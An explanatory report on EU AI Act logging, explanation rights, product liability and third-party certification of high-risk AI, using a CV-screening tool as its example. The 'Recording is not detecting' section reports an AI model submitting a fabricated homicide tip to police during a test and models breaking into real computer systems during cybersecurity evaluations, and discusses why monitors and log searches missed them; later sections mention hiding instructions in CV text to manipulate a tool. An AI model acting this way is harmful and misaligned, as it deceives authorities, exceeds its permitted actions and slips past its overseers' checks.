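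Janssen has designed, but not yet run, an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would receive a bare log, another would also see where information came from, and the last would receive both the relations and the legal categories. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the last panel on findings that depend on relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. The criterion would pass this test rather easily, because the last panel receives the information that the others lack. Giving one panel a real company's logs along with its ordinary documents would be more informative.

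The argument also does not cover discrimination, which Janssen treats as a pattern across many decisions rather than a fact about particular events. So even a log that fully met the criterion might not settle the rejected applicant's main complaint.

### Recording is not detecting

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks to do on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about the murder and had a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

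Anthropic's test logs recorded the submission, but the company didn't find it until 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Two days later, it published its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

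The police also had a record of the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it among the website's records after Anthropic contacted them. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the tip did little harm. Both organisations had a record of the event for more than two months without knowing about it.

A real-time alert might not have caught the tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those instructions might have treated the tip as an ordinary form submission. To catch it, someone would have had to anticipate false statements to the police, or at least submissions to government websites, before the test began.

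The AI Act did not govern this test. Under its general 15-day limit, a report nine days after discovery would have been on time, even though the tip was 81 days old by then.

A deliberate search of logs can miss incidents too. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did in tests, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in from January.

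Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four. This result is reassuring, but the first scan could have missed serious cases. Still, Anthropic could not have found the January break-in without the transcripts.

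### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that affects them and of the main elements of that decision. In practice, this right depends heavily on logs. It applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

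The rejected applicant would therefore ask the employer, not the vendor. A good log would let the employer tell her that the tool scored her CV at 38, that the threshold was 60 and that a recruiter confirmed the result in eleven seconds. This explains the tool's role clearly. It is less certain that the employer must also explain why she scored 38, because Article 86 refers to the main elements of the decision, not to the inner workings of the model. If the employer passed on the tool's written reasons, the explanation might be fluent but wrong.

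Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the EU's Court of Justice held that providing a complicated formula does not satisfy this right. The court suggested that a company might tell the person how different data would have changed the result. To do this for the applicant, the company would have to run the tool on an altered CV, so it would need the stored CV and a copy of the version that scored it.

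Like the incident-reporting rules, Article 86 formally began to apply in August 2026 but probably has no effect before December 2027. It sets no deadline for the applicant's request, so the employer may have lawfully deleted the log by the time she asks. The article does not create a presumption in her favour if the employer cannot explain its decision.

### Missing logs in a discrimination claim

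If the applicant sues for discrimination, she must first establish facts that suggest it. The employer then has to prove that it did not discriminate. Without a log, she may be unable to show how the tool treated other women. If she establishes the initial facts by other means, such as a statistical study of the tool, the employer may have no way to show why it rejected her without the log.

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in the Meister case in 2012. A company had rejected a software developer twice and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. The court held that EU law gave her no right to this information, but that a national court could count a refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. A court might treat an employer that withheld its AI logs the same way, but it would have less reason to if the employer had deleted them on a normal schedule,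 before anyone complained.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems in fault-based claims. It abandoned the proposal in 2025.

### Missing logs in a product liability claim

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, has stronger rules on evidence. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It will rarely help a rejected job applicant, because it covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm but, according to the preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss don't create liability by themselves.

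The directive would help a patient whose stroke went unnoticed because software misread her brain scan. To win compensation from the manufacturer, she must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her harm. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from her.

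The court must presume that the software was defective if any of the following is true:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence
- the patient shows that the software breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use

The preamble counts a product that lacks legally required logging as an example of a breach of safety requirements. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. She can rely on this presumption without explaining how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

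If a patient sues the manufacturer of diagnostic software over a missed stroke, the log may well be the manufacturer's best evidence. If it shows that the software flagged the stroke at 14:02 and a doctor dismissed the warning at 14:05, the manufacturer has a strong defence. If it shows that the software missed the stroke, the patient must still prove that the software was defective, because no diagnostic software finds every stroke. A run of similar misses after an update would be much better evidence of a defect.

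A missing log affects the two sides differently depending on why it is missing:

| Why the log is missing | Effect for the patient | Effect for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The software cannot log, although the law requires it | The court will probably presume a defect | It must disprove the defect without a log |
| The manufacturer has the log but defies an order to disclose it | The court presumes a defect | It must rebut the presumption with other evidence |
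| The manufacturer lawfully deleted the log before the claim | She probably has to rely on the rule for complex cases | It probably avoids an automatic presumption but loses a possible defence |
| Only the hospital has the log | She needs the hospital's cooperation or an order under national law | It needs the same |

Lawful deletion could well become the usual reason logs are missing. An injured patient normally has three years to sue after she learns of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and her right can last until ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep its logs much longer than the Act requires if it expects them to support its defence, and to delete them as soon as the Act allows if it expects them to reveal faults.

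## What would a third-party assessor examine?

A third-party assessor would read the vendor's documents, test the AI system, watch people use it, and return after its release to check that its performance hasn't changed. For most of the AI Act's requirements, the assessor would know what to examine but would have no agreed numerical threshold for passing.

Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening tool hires a certification body in September 2027, a few months before releasing the tool. The Act requires only internal control for hiring tools, so the assessment is voluntary and the two companies have to agree on the criteria. They choose the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists seven of these, from risk management in Article 9 to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15.

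### Scope and intended purpose

The assessor first needs to know exactly what to certify. The application lists model 3.2, CV reader 1.7 and settings 44, because changing any of them could change an applicant's score. It also states the system's intended purpose, which is to rank applicants for entry-level office and warehouse jobs from CVs in English or German, with a recruiter confirming each rejection.

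The vendor could have described the purpose more broadly, for instance as "supporting recruitment". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper on systems that change after release, calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice for providers. With a broad scope, fewer later changes need a new assessment. An assessor should accept a broad scope only if the tests are equally broad, and nobody can test a tool for every job in every language.

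### From legal requirement to check

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's obligations down into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 checks. Its tables list 53 "controls", in which the assessor reviews a document or procedure, and 13 "tests", which involve measuring how the system behaves.

For the CV tool, the seven requirements might lead to checks like these:

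| Requirement | Example of a check | Kind | Agreed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for misread CVs in the vendor's list of risks | Document review | None |
| Data | Count the women and older applicants in the test data | Measurement | None |
| Technical documentation | Compare the documented version with the running one | Document review | They must match |
| Logging | Submit 300 CVs and look for 300 records | Measurement | None for hiring |
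| Instructions for employers | Look for the tool's accuracy and known limits | Document review | They must be there |
| Human oversight | Watch recruiters deal with wrong scores | Measurement | None |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Count errors and try to manipulate the tool | Measurement | None |

Even some of the 13 tests listed by Buscemi and colleagues involve little testing by the assessor. For fairness, the assessor verifies that the vendor applies fairness metrics across protected groups. Taken literally, this would let a vendor pass with very poor results, as long as it had calculated and filed them. An assessor who uses the list therefore has to decide what results are acceptable. Buscemi and colleagues did not set out to prescribe pass marks, and a single accuracy threshold for hiring tools and surgical robots would make no sense.

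Some of the checks, such as those for an independent ethics committee or officer and for tamper-evident logs, go beyond the Act because Buscemi and colleagues also drew on other guidance. Both may be good ideas, but a certifier that promised to assess a tool against the Act could not fairly refuse the vendor a certificate for lacking an ethics committee.

Buscemi and colleagues tried their list on software that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. They turned the check for bias in the data into a check that the data contained a balanced mix of attacks, which has nothing to do with discrimination against people. Their table mixes completed work with recommendations and gives no measured results, so it shows that the list can be used to organise an assessment but not that using it reveals faults.

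### Documents and data

An assessor could use a more specific checklist to review the documents. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents 488 questions, written with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for recruitment tools built on another company's language model. At ten minutes a question, an assessor would need about 81 hours, or two working weeks, before any testing.

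Many of the questions are practical. Punzi and colleagues ask which CV formats and languages the developers planned for, how the tool extracts text from unstructured files, and which facts about an applicant the developers assume will predict job performance. As evidence, the vendor could show how scores change when it removes one item, such as the applicant's university, from each CV. Punzi and colleagues have not yet studied how well the questions work in real companies.

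The vendor may be unable to answer some of these questions if it built the tool on a closed general-purpose model, because the model's developer is only required to give it fairly general information. Fuller documentation of the training process and design choices is for the AI Office and national authorities. The vendor is still responsible for the tool's compliance, and can try to negotiate for more information in its contract with the developer.

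This also limits the data review. Punzi and colleagues consider a tool whose maker does no training of its own, so their data questions cover only the test data. Nobody outside the model's developer checks what the model learned about women, older people or foreign names from its original training data, so the assessor has to look for the effects in the tool's scores.

### What does a selection ratio of 0.75 show?

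The assessor runs the tool on 20,000 past applications from people who chose to state their sex. The tool scores 1,200 of the 8,000 women (15%) and 2,400 of the 12,000 men (20%) above the threshold. Dividing 15% by 20% gives a selection ratio of 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool would have to select 80 more women to reach 0.8. The rule helps identify cases that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't define discrimination. An employer can still justify a method with a ratio below 0.8, or lose in court over one with a higher ratio.

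EU law sets no such number. Courts ask whether, in the circumstances, a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage. In the Seymour-Smith case in 1999, 68.9% of women and 77.4% of men met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice thought that this did not, on its face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women met the condition, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time.

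A good reason to avoid a fixed threshold is that it ignores sample size. If a tool selects 6 of 40 women and 12 of 60 men, the ratio is also 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.875, and chance could easily explain the gap. With 20,000 applicants, chance is not a plausible explanation for a ratio of 0.75, or even for one of 0.85, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule.

Ruling out chance still doesn't show that the tool treats women worse than similar men. The assessor therefore separates the two kinds of job:

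| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 480 of 2,000 (24%) | 1,920 of 8,000 (24%) |
| Office jobs | 720 of 6,000 (12%) | 480 of 4,000 (12%) |
| All jobs | 1,200 of 8,000 (15%) | 2,400 of 12,000 (20%) |

Within each kind of job, the tool selects women and men at the same rate. The overall ratio is 0.75 because most of the women applied for office jobs, where the tool selects a smaller share of applicants of either sex. A ratio of 1.0 for all jobs could likewise hide discrimination in some of them.

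#### Conflicting measures of fairness

Equal selection rates are only one measure of fairness. An assessor could instead ask whether qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of selection, or whether the selected women are as likely to be qualified as the selected men. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on hiring software, explains that a tool cannot satisfy all such measures at once when the groups are qualified at different rates.

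Suppose 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women are qualified for a job. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 320 of 400 | 160 of 200 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 120 of 600 | 160 of 800 |
| All applicants selected | 44% | 32% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 73% | 50% |

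The tool gives equally qualified people equal chances, but its selection ratio is 0.73 and its choices are less reliable for women. Better documentation can't fix all of this, and someone has to choose which measure matters most. The calculation also depends on knowing who is qualified. If the vendor uses recruiters' past decisions to determine who is qualified, the recruiters' prejudices may be counted as correct answers.

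Harmonised standards could eventually settle some of these questions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists a European draft on managing bias, prEN 18283, among the unfinished standards. Choosing a measure is partly a political decision, so it matters who makes it and whether the public can follow the discussion. The European Ombudsman raised the issue of transparency in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

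### What do 300 tests without a failure show?

The assessor also checks how often the CV reader garbles an applicant's text by comparing the extracted text from 300 randomly chosen CVs with the originals, and finds no failures.

An assessor who runs 300 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. When no test fails, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

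A failure rate just under 1% would still affect almost 2,000 of the employer's 200,000 applicants a year. The calculation also depends on the tests being independent and the sample resembling real applications. If the vendor supplied 300 CVs based on the same template, the assessor would have run almost the same test 300 times.

Even a good random sample can miss rare kinds of CV. Suppose 0.5% of applicants use an unusual file format that the tool can never read. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of these CVs, although the fault would affect 1,000 people a year. The assessor should therefore test important formats and languages separately. Here it draws a further sample of 300 CVs, all scanned from paper, and the tool garbles 24 of them.

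### Recruiters, attacks and logs

For human oversight, Buscemi and colleagues suggest confirming that a person can take control of the system and assessing whether people can supervise it. An override button would satisfy the first check, but recruiters may not notice when they should press it. A better test is to give 20 recruiters 50 scored CVs each, with five deliberately wrong scores in every set, and count how many of the 100 errors they correct. If they corrected 31, it would be hard to call the oversight effective, although the Act gives no minimum.

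To test cybersecurity, the assessor tries to manipulate the tool by hiding instructions to the model in the text of a CV. The assessor also checks which employees can change the model, the threshold and the logs, because someone who can lower a threshold and then delete the record of the change could undermine the rest of the assessment.

Before release, there are no logs from ordinary use, but the assessor can compare the log of its own tests with its notes on what it did. If it submitted nine damaged files and the log contains no trace of them, the system is not recording failures.

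### Findings, corrections and the certificate

The assessor sends the vendor its findings, and the vendor responds to each:

| Finding | Vendor's response | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| The reader garbles 24 of 300 scanned CVs | It releases CV reader 1.8 | 300 new scanned CVs |
| The log omits nine damaged files | It adds a record for failures | More damaged files |
| Recruiters correct 31 of 100 wrong scores | It displays the CV passages behind each score | The same exercise with other recruiters |
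| The selection ratio for women is 0.75 | It explains the difference by the mix of jobs | Rates for each kind of job |

The assessor uses new CVs because the vendor could otherwise fix the 24 known failures without correcting the underlying fault. It also repeats some of its other tests in case the new reader introduced other errors.

In December 2027, the certifier issues the certificate. It should name the certified versions, jobs and languages and include the main test results, so that it is useful to an employer. The phrase "Certified under the AI Act" would be misleading, because the certificate has no legal role for a hiring tool.

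The assessor returns a year later, when real logs are available to sample. If a fault affects 2% of the records, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected record. But a fault that affected every application for one day would appear in only about 0.3% of the year's records, and the same sample would have roughly a one-in-three chance of including one. The assessor should therefore add records from the hours after each update and cases in which recruiters overruled the tool.

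### What does each kind of certificate cover?

The vendor could have bought something much cheaper and still called its tool "independently assessed".

| | Product certificate | Management-system certificate | One-off bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A named version of the tool | The vendor's procedures | Outcomes for selected groups |
| Typical evidence | Documents and tests of the tool | Documents, interviews and records | Selection rates |
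| Main gap | Later versions | Whether a given tool works well | Security, logging and most errors |
| After an update | The certifier must decide whether it still applies | It usually remains valid | The figures may be out of date |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for AI management systems. A company that follows it sets objectives for its use of AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, and reviews and improves its procedures. Buscemi and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act. Following it also doesn't create a presumption of conformity, because only EN 18286 does so for now.

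A well-run vendor can sell an unfair tool without breaking its own procedures. For example, its rules might require staff to test every release for bias, record the results and get a manager's approval. Staff could find that the tool gives mothers lower scores for career gaps and record this carefully, and the manager could still approve the release because the deadline is close. An auditor who checks whether the vendor followed its procedure would find every required record and signature. A good auditor might question the decision, but an audit of a company with ten products may examine the records of only two and could miss this tool.

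The management system becomes more important after the product assessment ends. A product certificate for model 3.2 doesn't cover how the vendor will handle later complaints or test model 3.3. A buyer would ideally want certificates for both the product and the management system. If only one is available, the product certificate is better evidence about a tool that rarely changes, but for a tool updated monthly, it could soon apply only to a version no longer in use.

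### Can a certificate cover a system that keeps changing?

CERRE describes four changes to a hiring tool that might or might not count as substantial modifications under the Act. CERRE leaves the difficult cases open and asks the Commission for guidance, so the middle column below is only a best guess:

| Change | New assessment under the Act? | Effect on the certificate's evidence |
|---|---|---|
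| An employer uses the tool for all its jobs | Probably, if the vendor specified only some jobs | No tests cover the new jobs |
| The tool learns from the latest year of applications | Not if the vendor planned for it and effects stay within its limits | Error rates may shift between groups |
| An employer lowers the threshold | Probably not, if the vendor's assessment covered that setting | Selection ratios may change |
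| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Probably, unless it planned for this | Nearly all the test results are out of date |

Under the Commission's existing guidance on product law, as CERRE summarises it, manufacturers do not have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a change does not affect. For example, a new handle on a kettle does not affect the heating element, so the element does not need retesting. It is hard to know which behaviours a change to a language model will leave unaffected, so an assessor has to rerun many of the old tests to find out.

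Companies may also choose their methods to avoid a new assessment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer could steer a model through prompts instead of training it further, and then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. A certifier should therefore judge a change by its effect on test results, not by the technique. CERRE also suggests performance thresholds as one possible aid, where feasible. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to CERRE's series, and companies like these would benefit from clear and lenient rules, although CERRE states that its authors work independently.)

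Some changes can affect the tool's scores without changing the model's version number. Suppose the tool looks up profiles of successful employees before it scores an applicant, and the employer adds 2,000 profiles, mostly of men. The model is still version 3.2, but it may now score women lower. The certificate needs to cover this retrieval data too, and the log should record which version of the data the tool used.

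A change to one system can also cause harm in another. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to determine when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system was validated on the old estimates and may now perform worse. Certifying each system separately would not reveal this, so someone also has to test them together.

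#### Periodic reassessment

The simplest solution is to reassess the tool every year. This works well for a tool that changes once or twice a year, but if the vendor updates it every month, most versions will never get an outside test. The vendor also knows when the assessor is coming and can postpone a risky update until afterwards.

#### Changes approved in advance

Assessors can also approve a plan for future changes. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can authorise such a plan together with a medical device. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that later changes, such as retraining, then need no new application if they follow the agreed protocol and meet preset acceptance criteria. If a change fails the criteria, the agency's non-binding guidance recommends that manufacturers record it and not implement it.

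The AI Act's exemption for planned changes works similarly, but for a hiring tool the vendor approves its own plan. An outside certifier could set specific limits, such as requiring that the monthly retraining use only applications of the same kind and that the new version pass the old tests.

To apply these limits, the certifier should compare each version with the one it originally certified. If the plan instead lets the selection ratio within a kind of job fall by 0.02 compared with the previous month, a tool that starts at 0.90 could reach 0.66 after a year without breaking the rule. The certifier should also keep some test CVs secret, or the vendor may gradually adapt the tool to the test.

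*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) takes this approach further for AI agents that handle credit applications. The agents can make only a fixed set of changes, all to the software around the model. An automatic gate accepts or rejects each change under a fixed rule and writes its decision to a hash-chained log before the change takes effect. An examiner can then verify that no change bypassed the gate. The log is not evidence that the rule is good, so the assessor must examine the rule before approving the plan.

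#### Certificates that depend on logs

A certifier could link certification to real-time logging by keeping the certificate valid only while the logs support it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) interprets the Act's post-market monitoring as a continuous check on whether the provider still has the system it originally assessed. The provider runs this check itself, but a certifier could require access to the results as a condition of certification.

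For the CV tool, the certificate might remain valid as long as:

- records keep arriving, and their fingerprints match the ones the certifier holds
- every version in the log has passed the agreed tests
- the shares of very low scores and overruled scores stay within set limits
- selection rates for each kind of job stay within set limits

Suppose the update that misreads two-column CVs arrives on 1 March 2028, three months after the certifier issued the certificate. With annual reassessment, the certificate could remain valid until December. If its validity depended on the logs, the jump in very low scores could trigger an alert within hours, and the certifier could suspend the certificate and warn employers the same day.

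Logs can't replace tests, though. They show that the tool rejected an applicant but not whether she would have done the job well, because the employer never hired her. A tool could become steadily worse at recognising good applicants while its average scores and selection rates stayed the same. To detect this, the certifier has to keep submitting CVs for which it has good reason to expect a particular score.

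Frequent updates also make test results less informative. If the certifier submits 300 test CVs over a year and finds no failures, it can conclude that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only if the tool stays the same. If the vendor releases a new version every month, each version gets 25 tests, and passing all 25 shows only that its failure rate is below about 11%. To show a rate below about 1% for every version, the certifier would need to run 300 tests on each, which is feasible if software can check the results but expensive if people have to read the CVs.

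Some systems may change too unpredictably for any of these methods. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They propose using monitoring data in periodic reassessments, so that a provider doesn't need full recertification after every change. This seems right for monthly retraining within agreed limits. But if the vendor replaces the underlying model, the old logs come from a different system, so the certifier should test the tool again before any employer uses it.

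## Who could certify high-risk AI?

Any company may offer to certify a CV-screening tool, because the EU AI Act does not regulate voluntary certificates. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, mainly for biometric systems and AI in regulated products, the certificate must normally come from a notified body. Member states have been slow to designate these bodies, and the European Commission cited the delays as one of its reasons for proposing the 2026 amendment.

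### From accreditation to certificate

Suppose a German laboratory wants to certify the face-recognition software that football clubs use to spot banned fans. The chain of authority has four links:

1. The national accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent and impartial. Each member state has only one such body, which is a non-profit public authority.
2. The notifying authority decides whether the laboratory meets the AI Act's requirements. If it does, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.
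3. The laboratory, now a notified body, assesses the software and issues or refuses a certificate.
4. The vendor, as the provider, signs the declaration of conformity and remains responsible for the software.

Accreditation is legally optional. A laboratory can instead give the notifying authority other documents to prove its competence. But accreditation saves time, because the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object to an accredited laboratory and two months to object to any other.

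Assessors must be notified, and under the European Union's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), an authority may notify only those that satisfy Article 31. Germany plans to rely on the authorities that already notify assessors in each product sector, according to *Notification*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator. The regulator already handles notified bodies for radio equipment, so it will also handle those that assess AI in that equipment.

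### What Article 31 requires

| Requirement | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|
| Independence | Have no ties to the vendor, its competitors or anyone else with an economic interest in the software |
| Competence | Have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kind of AI |
| Insurance | Insure itself against liability, unless the member state accepts the liability |
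| Confidentiality | Keep the vendor's information secret, except from the authorities or where the law requires disclosure |

The laboratory must also be a legal entity in a member state and protect its computers adequately. Neither its managers nor its assessors may help design, develop or market high-risk AI. The Act also bars consultancy that could compromise their judgement, so a laboratory that had advised the vendor on its training data could not certify the software. The vendor may still choose and pay its assessor, which creates a conflict of interest that Article 31 doesn't remove.

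The competence requirement limits how much the laboratory can outsource. The laboratory may subcontract particular tasks if the vendor agrees, but it remains responsible for the work and needs staff who can judge whether the subcontractor did it well. Article 31 doesn't specify how many staff, which qualifications or how much insurance the laboratory needs, so national authorities could apply it quite differently.

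### Why accreditors prefer a product standard

Accreditation bodies check assessors against international standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to organisations that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 to those that certify products, processes and services. Neither the EU nor the member states have prescribed a standard for assessors who follow Annex VII, the AI Act's procedure for notified bodies.

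The European association of accreditation bodies, quoted by Jacobs and colleagues, recommends ISO/IEC 17065 because Annex VII is "based on more than just a QMS audit". The assessor must also examine a particular system's technical documentation, which the association regards as product certification. The recommendation isn't binding, but it seems right. Accreditation for management systems alone would show that an assessor can audit the vendor's procedures, but not that it can tell whether the software confuses one fan with another.

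For AI in products, the preferred standard depends on the product law. Some boats and radio equipment can go through module H, in which the assessor approves the manufacturer's quality system. For several of these procedures, the association prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1 but adds that auditors must know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it. In three other cases, it prefers ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, with no extra requirements. Assessors checking the same AI Act requirements may therefore have had to prove quite different skills.

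### What changed in 2026

#### A single application

An assessor that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can now submit one application and go through one assessment. If it already holds designations under several product laws, it needs to apply for AI Act designation only once and can reuse its existing documents. However, the combined procedure is available only where the product law also provides for it. Until a product law does so, assessors in that sector gain much less from the change.

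#### The interim power

Notified bodies from the product sectors may start assessing AI in the products they cover without a separate AI designation if their existing notification shows that they meet the parts of Article 31 on independence, consultancy, integrity and competence. The 2024 text set no time limit on this power, but the amendment requires them to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The interim power does not cover biometric systems outside these products.

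The amendment is unclear about what happens after that date. According to its explanatory text, the power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the obligations for AI in products begin. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying, which suggests a body that applied in time could continue while it waited for a decision. The article carries more legal weight, but a manufacturer that expects its certificate in spring 2028 should ask its notified body what it plans to do.

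The competence condition could also be a problem, because a body that a member state notified for medical devices in 2020 may never have had to prove that its staff understand machine learning. On a strict reading of the condition, that body could not use the interim power.

#### Codes for each type of system

Annex XIV, which the amendment added, contains 22 codes that define what each notified body may assess. Eleven refer to product laws, three to types of biometric system and eight to AI technologies. An authority can combine them, for example:

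| System | Code for the use | Code for the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at a stadium | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Software that infers emotions from callers' voices | AIB 0203, emotion recognition | AIH 0202, signals and audio |
| Software that looks for strokes in brain scans | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, images and video |

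A body designated only for the codes in the last row could assess the stroke software but not a medical device that uses generative AI. This limit should stop assessors from accepting work they don't understand. It also means a provider could find several notified bodies for medical AI but none for the technology it uses.

The code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Another code, AIH 0301, covers systems based on general-purpose models, which most current AI agents run on. The annex doesn't specify whether the assessor of such an agent needs one code or both. Requiring both would be sensible, since an assessor may know how to test a model's text but not how to test what an agent does with an email account. Uses such as hiring have no code, so AIH 0401 would matter only for agents in regulated products or biometric systems.

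### The AI Office as assessor

Article 75(1e) makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any compulsory outside assessment of certain systems. These are mainly biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must entrust the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. If a notified body does the work badly, the Commission can end the arrangement immediately.

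The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body's costs. Because the Commission assigns the work, the provider presumably can't pick the most lenient assessor. This makes the arrangement more independent than the ordinary one, in which the provider both chooses and pays the assessor.

The AI Office could hardly do all the testing itself. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, shortly before the Commission gained new powers over the most advanced models. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of them filled by existing staff, for its new supervisory tasks and a testing environment for companies. But delegating the testing works only if member states have designated notified bodies with the right codes.

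### Who has been designated?

Article 35 of the EU AI Act, reproduced online by activeMind.legal, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out. The Commission does this in a database called NANDO. Providers need to confirm that an assessor is listed there, because assessors sometimes advertise accreditation as though it were enough.

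The testing company DEKRA announced on 10 March 2026 that it was the first body accredited for biometric systems under the AI Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. DEKRA (2026) described itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems, and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* repeated the claim. However, a notifying authority must also notify DEKRA before it has that authority, and DEKRA's announcement does not mention notification.

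The announcement also came four months before the EU adopted the Annex XIV codes, which notifying authorities must now use. A vendor that wants a certificate from DEKRA should therefore check DEKRA's NANDO entry for codes AIB 0201 to 0203 before paying. The obligations for biometric systems now begin on 2 December 2027, so the vendor has more time than DEKRA suggested in March, when it urged manufacturers to get certified before August 2026.

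The Act's rules on notification have applied since August 2025, but Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. It argued that the EU and the member states first had to adopt further rules. Team-NB's members have an interest in warning of delays because they want designation to be quick and simple, but their experience with medical devices suggests the warning is worth taking seriously.

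### How long does it take to build capacity?

In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices and required every notified body in the sector to obtain a new designation. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows how slowly their number grew:

| Year | Designated bodies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 |
| 2021 | 25 |
| 2022 | 36 |
| 2023 | 42 |
| 2024 | 50 |
| 2025 | 52 |

The number of notified bodies nearly tripled in five years, but demand was also high. Manufacturers had submitted 31,101 applications by the end of 2025, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed all the notified bodies for the Commission. The bodies had issued 11,359 certificates for quality management systems and 5,802 for products, and had refused 944 applications. The applications include withdrawn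 ones and requests to change existing certificates, so the remainder were not all awaiting a decision.

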